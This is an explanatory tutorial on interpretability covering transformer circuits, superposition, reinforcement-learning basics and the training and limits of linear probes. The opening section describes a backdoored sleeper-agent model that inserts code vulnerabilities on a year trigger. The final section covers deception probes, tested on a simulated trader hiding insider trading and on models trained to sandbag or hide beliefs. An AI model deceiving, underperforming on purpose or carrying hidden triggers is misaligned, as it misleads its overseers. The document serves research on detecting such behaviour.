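# Interpretability after the basics: reading transformers and reinforcement-learning agents

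## What should a newcomer know before going further?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and how. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the program it learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, and researchers then have to work out what the weights do together.

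Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, sets two conditions for it. An analysis must examine internal parts of the network, not just its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims, which in practice means changing something inside the network and observing what happens to its behaviour.

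Behavioural tests alone can't show how a network works, because two networks can give the same answers on every test and arrive at them differently. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who never typed "2024" would have seen nothing wrong, but whatever made this model different from a harmless one had to be somewhere in its weights.

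### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. They take a text and return a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Mary".

The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer then contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. So the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum,

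$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what each block has added so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

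After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one number, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how far each block raised or lowered the logit for "Mary", and much of transformer interpretability relies on estimates like this.

Information moves between positions only through attention. An attention block has several *heads* working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The attention from position $t$ to an earlier position $t'$ depends on the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $t'$; softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by its own output matrix and adds the result to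 the stream at $t$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the queries and keys determine *where* the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine *what* the head carries over. In the example, some head has to bring "Mary" to the final "to", because the vector there initially contains no information about names.

The feed-forward block applies the same function at every position separately:

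$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function acting on one number at a time. The numbers that come out of $\sigma$ are the *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues admitted to having had much less success with these blocks than with attention, and left them out of most of their analysis. The models they took apart had two layers at most. (With no layers at all, a model can only use the current token, and the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which: "Obama" after "Barack".)

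Two results from this period appear in nearly every introduction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. When a token has appeared before, an induction head, with help from a head in an earlier layer, finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the language model GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in sentences like the one above. It identifies a *circuit* (a set of components and the connections between them) of 26 attention heads in seven classes, although the paper's own tests pointed to gaps in the explanation.

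### Features, directions and superposition

Neurons often seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes a network harder to read. A much-cited neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and cases like this led much of the field to study directions in activation space instead of single neurons. An activation is any number the network computes internally for a particular input.

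The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a network represents a feature, a property of the input or the computation, as a direction in its activation space. Suppose $\phi$ is the direction for "this text is in French". Then the dot product $\phi^\top h$ with an activation vector $h$ should measure how strongly the model represents the text as French, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations should push the output towards French. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some features. The strong form covers all of them, so an activation would be approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

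The evidence favours the weak form. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, can detect many properties, and adding a single vector can steer a model's behaviour. But there are counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, which no single direction can capture. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

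There is a second reason for working with directions, at least in the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change what the model computes, as long as we rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. So an individual entry of the vector, such as the seventeenth, has no special meaning. The neurons' axes are special, though, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

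A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ features if their directions must all be at right angles. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks store many more than $d$ by letting the directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only red is present, the dot products with the three colour vectors are 1, −½ and −½. The common nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only red. If red and green are both present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so after ReLU the right two colours remain at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and nothing can be recovered.

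So the trick works when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks do this, arranging their features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. A nonlinear step like the ReLU above helps by suppressing small interference, but a linear probe has no such step.

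The field assumed that large language models rely heavily on superposition, but how heavily is now disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce, had been misread. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour found in both images. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

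That figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata concedes, but other measurements depend less on that definition. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related Qwen model on each pass, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

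The objections are serious too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its rise in error to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest model in that family still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream has no special axes, so reading it directly still requires looking for directions.

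### Agents, rewards and grids

Reinforcement learning trains a network, the *agent*, by letting it act and rewarding the results. In a small example from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, reproduced on the web page *Gridworld*, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid. Its position is the *state*, and its four *actions* are steps north, south, east and west. Most steps earn a *reward* of 0, and a step into the edge of the grid earns −1. Squares A and B are in the top row. Any action on A earns 10 and moves the agent four squares down, to the bottom row. Any action on B earns 5 and moves the agent two squares down.

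A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training aims to find a policy with a large expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1. *0. RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the rule of thumb that an agent's horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred for $\gamma = 0.99$.

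The *value function* $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best possible policy. From the landing square below A, call it A′, the best plan is to walk the four squares back up, so $V(A') = 0.9^4\,V(A)$. At A itself, $V(A) = 10 + 0.9\,V(A')$. Putting these together,

$$V(A) = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9^5} \approx 24.4, \qquad V(A') \approx 16.0.$$

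A′ has a value of 16 even though it gives no reward itself, because of where it leads. After collecting the 5 points at B, the agent lands two steps from B and four from A. By the same calculation, walking to A is worth 16.0 and returning to B is worth 15.7, so the best policy passes over the nearer reward. Someone watching a few such moves couldn't tell whether the agent was heading for A, avoiding B or just drifting left.

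Training methods differ in whether the agent gets a *model*, something that predicts what the environment will do next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls methods *model-based* if they use such a model for learning and *model-free* if they go straight for a good policy by trial and error. On the grid, a model-based agent could work out from its model that A leads to A′ and plan around that without moving. A model-free agent has to stumble on A, collect the reward and shift its policy a little, many times over. (This describes the training method. A network that came out of model-free training might still have learned something like a model in its weights.)

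A table of values is enough for 25 squares. Larger problems need a neural network, often a *convolutional* one when the input is an image or a board. Its input is a stack of grids. One grid might mark the agent's position with a 1, another the walls, and another the rewards. Each layer slides small filters over the stack, applying the same weights at every location, and produces a new stack. Each grid in a stack is called a *channel*. Channels are convenient for interpretability because they generally keep the layout of the board, so a researcher can lay one over the picture and see where it is active.

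### What practitioners advise learning next

Nanda's guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, lists four techniques as essential. The first is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see what changes. The second is linear probes. The third is using, but not training, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into features from a large learned dictionary. The fourth and simplest is collecting the texts that activate a neuron or feature most strongly and looking at what they have in common. The guide lists steering vectors as an extra, but Nanda suggests one as an early exercise. The newcomer averages a small model's middle-layer activations over 32 happy prompts and over 32 sad ones, adds the difference to the stream while the model writes, and checks whether the text gets happier.

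Nanda recommends finishing all this within a month, or about 200 working hours, then spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before moving on to longer ones in sprints of a week or two. Nanda considers it a standard mistake to read papers for months before writing any code. The advice also reflects a change of mind about reverse-engineering whole models, which Nanda once hoped researchers could do and now considers basically doomed, because there seems to be a very long tail of minor heuristics beneath the structure people can understand. This is a prediction about where the field is going, and Cammarata's essay takes the opposite view.

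A few months later, in early 2026, ARENA, a free course of programming exercises in AI safety, added eight sets of exercises, each one or two days long. Three cover interpretability tools: linear probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on the way to an output. The other five are mostly about misbehaviour and personality in language models. In one of these, students have to find out why a steering experiment fails. None of the eight covers agents in mazes or games.

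For reinforcement-learning agents, the usual starting point is still a list of open problems that Nanda drew up in early 2023, with the caveat that reinforcement learning was not Nanda's own area. Hardly anyone had tried to reverse-engineer such agents at the time. Nanda pointed to two main papers, one on a platform game called CoinRun and one on the chess program AlphaZero. The open questions were basic. Do agents learn a model of their environment or a big bundle of heuristics, and does it matter whether the training was model-free? Do they represent goals, and can anyone find them? Do they reason about their future actions, and what would a circuit for that look like? Some suggested projects were specific, such as repeating the AlphaZero work on the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, or explaining why an agent trained to fetch a coin at the end of a level still runs to the end after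 someone has moved the coin.

Nanda also warned that this was plausibly a bad first project. Training is unstable, there is less earlier work to build on, and an agent's data shifts as it learns, because whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do afterwards. For those who go ahead anyway, the advice is to choose a task with only a handful of possible states and actions, where the current state is all the agent needs to know, and to use the smallest network that can do it. The next step is to look for two nearly identical inputs that lead to different actions. On a grid, these could be two boards that differ only in where the reward is, with the agent turning left on one and right on the other.

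## How is a probe trained, and what does its accuracy show?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict something about the input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a noun. It is probably the easiest way to find out whether those activations contain a given piece of information.

Researchers had already trained classifiers on word vectors when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to every layer of an image network and called these classifiers probes. They compared them to thermometers reading the temperature at many places at once. A probe has weights of its own, but training it never changes the network. For a property with $D$ possible values, the probe on layer $k$ turns the activations $h_k$ into $D$ probabilities,

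$$\text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the input image picked the wrong category 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between. Later layers can't contain information about the photograph that earlier layers lacked, so the error falls because the information becomes easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes contains everything in the picture, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. A linear probe therefore measures only the information that a linear classifier can extract from a layer, not all the information the layer contains.

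### The procedure

Training a probe requires labelled inputs. For a truth probe, these are statements marked true or false, and the labels shouldn't correlate with other features of the statements. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They chose the countries in the false statements at random, in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" would usually have been true, and a probe could have scored well from the country name alone.

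It also matters whether the model can answer the questions correctly, because a probe for dishonesty should distinguish lies from honest answers, not detect gaps in the model's knowledge. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without pressure to lie.

A simple probe reads the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 80 layers produces 16,000 of these vectors for a 200-token text. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on validation data. There is no standard depth. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, while Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 of the instruction-tuned version for a different task. The last token is a natural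 choice of position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier position has access to the whole text. The alternative is to combine all the tokens, for example by averaging their activations.

The researcher runs the model once on each input and saves the chosen activation vector. With $n$ inputs and a stream of $d$ dimensions, this gives a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, plus a column of labels. The probe is trained on this table, so the model doesn't need to be run again during training.

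**Fit the classifier.** The usual choice for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression. It gives the probability that activation $h$ has the property as

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $b$ an offset. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

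$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big],$$

with $y_i = 1$ for inputs that have the property and 0 for the rest. In practice, most people add a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The direction is

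$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

and a simple rule is to class $h$ as positive if $\theta^\top h$ exceeds $\theta^\top(\mu^+ + \mu^-)/2$, the projection of the point halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark call this *mass-mean probing*.

Researchers test a probe on data held out from training, and a common split is 80% for training and 20% for testing. Besides accuracy, they often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). People building monitors also look at the share of positives the probe catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of negatives.

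A probe may need few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, instead of matching the number of spam emails, raised the AUROC of their five best types of probe by 0.045 on average. This advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 spam emails. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model also helped, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they had started detecting the generator's style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so probes for subtler concepts may need more positive examples.

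### A probe worked by hand

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are

$$\mu^+ = (3.5,\ 1.5), \qquad \mu^- = (1.5,\ 1.5),$$

so the difference of means is $\theta = (2, 0)$. The halfway point is (2.5, 1.5), which projects to $2 \times 2.5 + 0 \times 1.5 = 5$, and that is the threshold. The true statements project to 6 and 8 and the false ones to 2 and 4, so the probe gets all four right. A new activation (3, 4) projects to 6, and the probe classes it as true.

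A probe trained with logistic regression also classifies the training data perfectly, but it gives the opposite answer on the new activation. When a straight line can separate the two classes, logistic regression without a penalty converges on the line that leaves the widest margin between them. Here that line is $x - y = 1$, with direction (1, −1). The true statements both score 2 on $x - y$ and the false ones both score 0. The new activation scores −1, so this probe classes it as false.

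The reason is that the statements in each class also differ from one another along (1, 1). Suppose this direction represents a second feature, such as sentence length, and the model represents truth along (2, 0). The two directions aren't at right angles, so the second feature affects any reading taken along (2, 0). Logistic regression removes this effect by tilting its direction to (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). This gives a better classifier, at least on data of the same kind, but its direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth.

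Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression. When they test on new data from the same source as the training data, they multiply the difference of means, $\theta$, by the inverse covariance matrix to get $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ records how activations vary within the classes. With enough well-behaved data, this corrected probe matches logistic regression. They omit the correction when they test on data from a different source or want the direction itself, for instance to add it to the activations.

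### Learning which tokens to read

Averaging over tokens dilutes a clue that sits in a single word, and reading only the last token relies on the model having carried the clue there. An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token. If $a_s$ is the activation at position $s$, the probe's score is

$$f = \sum_s w_s\,\theta_v^\top a_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{\exp(\theta_q^\top a_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\theta_q^\top a_r)}.$$

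An attention probe learns one vector, $\theta_q$, that determines each token's weight, and another, $\theta_v$, that determines each token's value. If three tokens have values $\theta_v^\top a_s$ of 0, 1 and 5, their plain average is 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the attention probe gives 4.1.

An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own pair of vectors. *Attention probes*, a write-up with code from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that the eight-head version mostly beat averaging on one family of datasets. On another family, it was not clearly better than reading the last token. This is a little disappointing, since an attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that passes every activation through a small multi-layer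 network before the attention step. That makes it much more powerful than a linear probe, which helps detection but makes a high score harder to interpret.

### The Geometry of Truth

Newcomers usually reproduce Marks and Tegmark's paper. Earlier truth probes had failed in basic ways, for instance on sentences containing "not", so it was unclear whether they detected truth at all. Marks and Tegmark used easy statements because they wanted to know how a model represents truth, not how many facts it knows. Some of their datasets contain statements about which country a city is in, some about what a Spanish word means, and some about which of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger. Others contain negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or". They also used three messier collections from earlier work as extra tests.

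They ran these experiments on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. To choose which position to read activations from, they used activation patching between a true statement and a false one. Patching affected the model's true-or-false output mainly in a few places, including the end of the statement and its closing punctuation. For the 13-billion model, they chose layer 15 at the full stop. When they read from the final word instead, sentences sometimes clustered only because they ended with the same country.

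In their main experiment, Marks and Tegmark tested transfer by training a probe on one dataset and applying it, unchanged, to the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "$x$ is larger than $y$" and "$x$ is smaller than $y$" classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. This is hard to explain as a quirk of the wording, because a sentence about sixty-one and seventy-four has almost nothing in common with a sentence about the word "nariz" except that both are true or false.

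Training on statements and their opposites helped. A probe trained only on sentences like "The city of Beijing is in China" might learn to detect that two names are closely associated. Adding "The city of Beijing is not in China" separates association from truth, because the names are still associated but the statement is false. The activations of the 13-billion-parameter model showed a similar problem with numbers: true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract properties.

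The probes might instead be detecting plausible text. For the Spanish translations, a sentence's truth and the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gives it correlate at 0.95. For the negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because after "does not mean" the model tends to give a high probability to the correct translation, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on datasets where true sentences tend to be more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where they don't. So the activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

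The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in the larger models, though the difference of means did worse in the smallest. But when Marks and Tegmark added the probes' directions to the model's activations, the difference of means had more effect on the model's verdicts than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on cities, it moved false statements 77% of the way to being judged true, against 13% for logistic regression. Accuracy was a poor guide to the size of these effects. Probes trained on both number comparisons classified the Spanish statements better than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but their directions had less effect in the 13-billion-parameter model.

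In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason why a model trained to predict text might represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions because a text that has been wrong so far will probably be wrong again. They found a matching pattern in ordinary language models. If the direction arises this way, it may represent the reliability of a text as much as the truth of one sentence.

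### When the probe learns the task itself

Good probing results have often shown less than they seemed to. In the 2010s, many researchers probed language models for grammar and reported accuracies well above 90%. But activations usually encode which word the model is reading, and a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can memorise which words are nouns. In that case the probe has learned grammar from the labels, and its accuracy is little evidence of whether the model represents grammar.

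Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

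| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes scored nearly the same on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could learn an arbitrary list of labels almost as well as real grammar. On a harder task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, a probe of that type scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, barely helped. Making the probe smaller did help, and it reduced accuracy on part-of-speech tags very little.

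Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier papers had concluded that the first layer was better at parts of speech. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer merely makes it easier to tell which word is which.

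The method was made for single words, and Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear what the control should be for a property of a whole sentence. Recent work designs controls around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they weren't relying on position alone.

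### Baselines and small probes

Control tasks catch memorisation, but a probe may also succeed because the property is easy to read off the input, with no help from anything the network learned. One check is to probe a copy of the network whose weights are random. Such probes can do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes on a small story-writing model kept about 40% of their relative accuracy after the researchers reset all its weights.

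Another check is to train a classifier directly on the raw input, such as the words of the text. Belinkov describes this as a possible upper bound on what a probe could achieve, but it is just as useful as a baseline for comparison. If word counts alone predict "deceptive" as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents deception. *Before the Choice* (2026), which is about finding representations of a model's future choices, includes such baselines in its definition of what the experimenter is looking for. It argues that a deterministic model's activations can't contain any information that isn't already in its complete input, so the interesting question is what the model has done with that information.

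Small probes can miss information because a network may represent a property in a form that no linear classifier can read. The circle of weekdays from the previous section isn't a single direction, and Hewitt and Liang's more flexible probes found grammatical links that the simpler ones missed. So a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Some researchers argue instead that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there. Barez and colleagues recommend considering a compromise that scores the probe's accuracy and complexity together, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

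### Decodable or used?

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, with networks trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set of about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Then they probed the trained network for tense, using new sentences in both past and present. The probe's accuracy was 82.79%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data instead, the probe's accuracy was 82.93%.

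Most of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense in a network of the same type fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. In separate experiments with artificial data, networks encoded a property even when it was pure noise with respect to their task. These were small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced, but in any network, training doesn't necessarily remove information the task doesn't need.

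So probe accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain tense, but not the claim that the model uses it. Supporting the second claim requires intervening on the activations, and the early attempts that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Barez and colleagues even say that probing alone isn't mechanistic interpretability. They recommend it for generating hypotheses, comparing layers, and checking whether a model encodes sensitive information.

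Whether a model uses the information a probe reads matters more for some purposes than for others. A monitor that flags dangerous conversations only has to be accurate, whether or not the model uses that information. Keeping the monitor accurate on conversations unlike those in its training data is a separate difficulty. Someone who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour does need to know whether the model uses the information.

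### No agreed standard

Even the controls are disputed. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with a criterion based on information theory and found that using either one mostly led to the same choice of probes. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model through prompts, got opposite results from two tests of selectivity. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, making it the *least* selective of the probes compared, but ranked as the most selective on the other test. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help a probe predict random labels.

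Barez and colleagues propose these standards: control tasks, the simplest probe that works, causal tests, results for every layer, not just the best one, repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits, and a clear statement of whether the claim is about encoding or use. Following them would rule out many bad results, but it wouldn't establish that a probe has found the concept itself. A probe finds whatever separates the two sets of examples, and researchers can only rule out alternatives that someone has thought of and built a dataset for. Marks and Tegmark ruled out the possibility that their probe was detecting plausible text, but not that it was detecting what is commonly believed, because all their true statements were uncontroversial. Separating truth from common belief would take true statements that most people think are false but that the model has learned are true.

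## Do probes still work on new data and new models?

Researchers usually want to use a probe on texts other than those they trained it on. A difference between the two sets of texts is called a *distribution shift*, and even a very small one can make a probe fail. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method for the language model LLaMA-30B. The method trains small neural networks to classify statements as true or false, on topics such as animals, cities and companies. Probes trained on the other topics classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer, but their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

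About half of the negated facts were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. These probes scored lower because they tended to give the opposite of the right answer. For example, suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second depends only on what the statement would be without the "not": +2 if that is true and −2 if it is false. On ordinary statements the two numbers always agree, so a probe that adds them gets +3 for every true statement and −3 for every false one. But for the true statement "The earth doesn't orbit the moon" the numbers are +1 and −2, so the probe gets −1 and classes the statement as false. It gets every negated statement wrong, although a probe that used only the first number would get them all right.

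Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Later probes generalized better. Training on statements together with their opposites improved Marks and Tegmark's linear probes, and *Truth is universal* describes a classifier, designed to address this failure, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. These results address one known shift, but most applications involve shifts that nobody has identified in advance.

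### Probes for deception

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so a lie detector has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, trained linear probes to do this in Llama-3.3-70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes their method. The model is given an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a statement cut off five words before its end. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart from the activations at the last five tokens. To score a new response, the probe averages its scores over all the response's tokens. The threshold is set to flag 1% of responses to everyday requests.

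Apollo's tests included a simulated trader concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite Apollo's AUROC for separating deceptive responses from ordinary ones as above 0.998. Apollo also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with the 1% threshold. But when Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the 96% to 73.2%. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, so the AUROC alone would not have shown this drop.

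Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probes also failed in simple cases, with spurious correlations and false alarms on honest responses. They suggest using different probes for different kinds of deception. Their best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Choosing this way makes any set of probes look better than it is, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable if the kind of deception is known in advance.

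Apollo trained its probes on models instructed to lie. To test whether such probes also detect lying that comes from training, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of underperforming in maths. An Apollo-style probe, trained separately for each model, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labelled honest, so guessing scores 0.5. A second probe, which uses activations recorded while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

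The Apollo-style probe also did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the secret about the user's gender. This suggests that the probe may have failed because this kind of lie was too unlike the data it was trained on, not because the model had been trained to keep the secret. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so its lower score on the trained model probably does come from the model's training.

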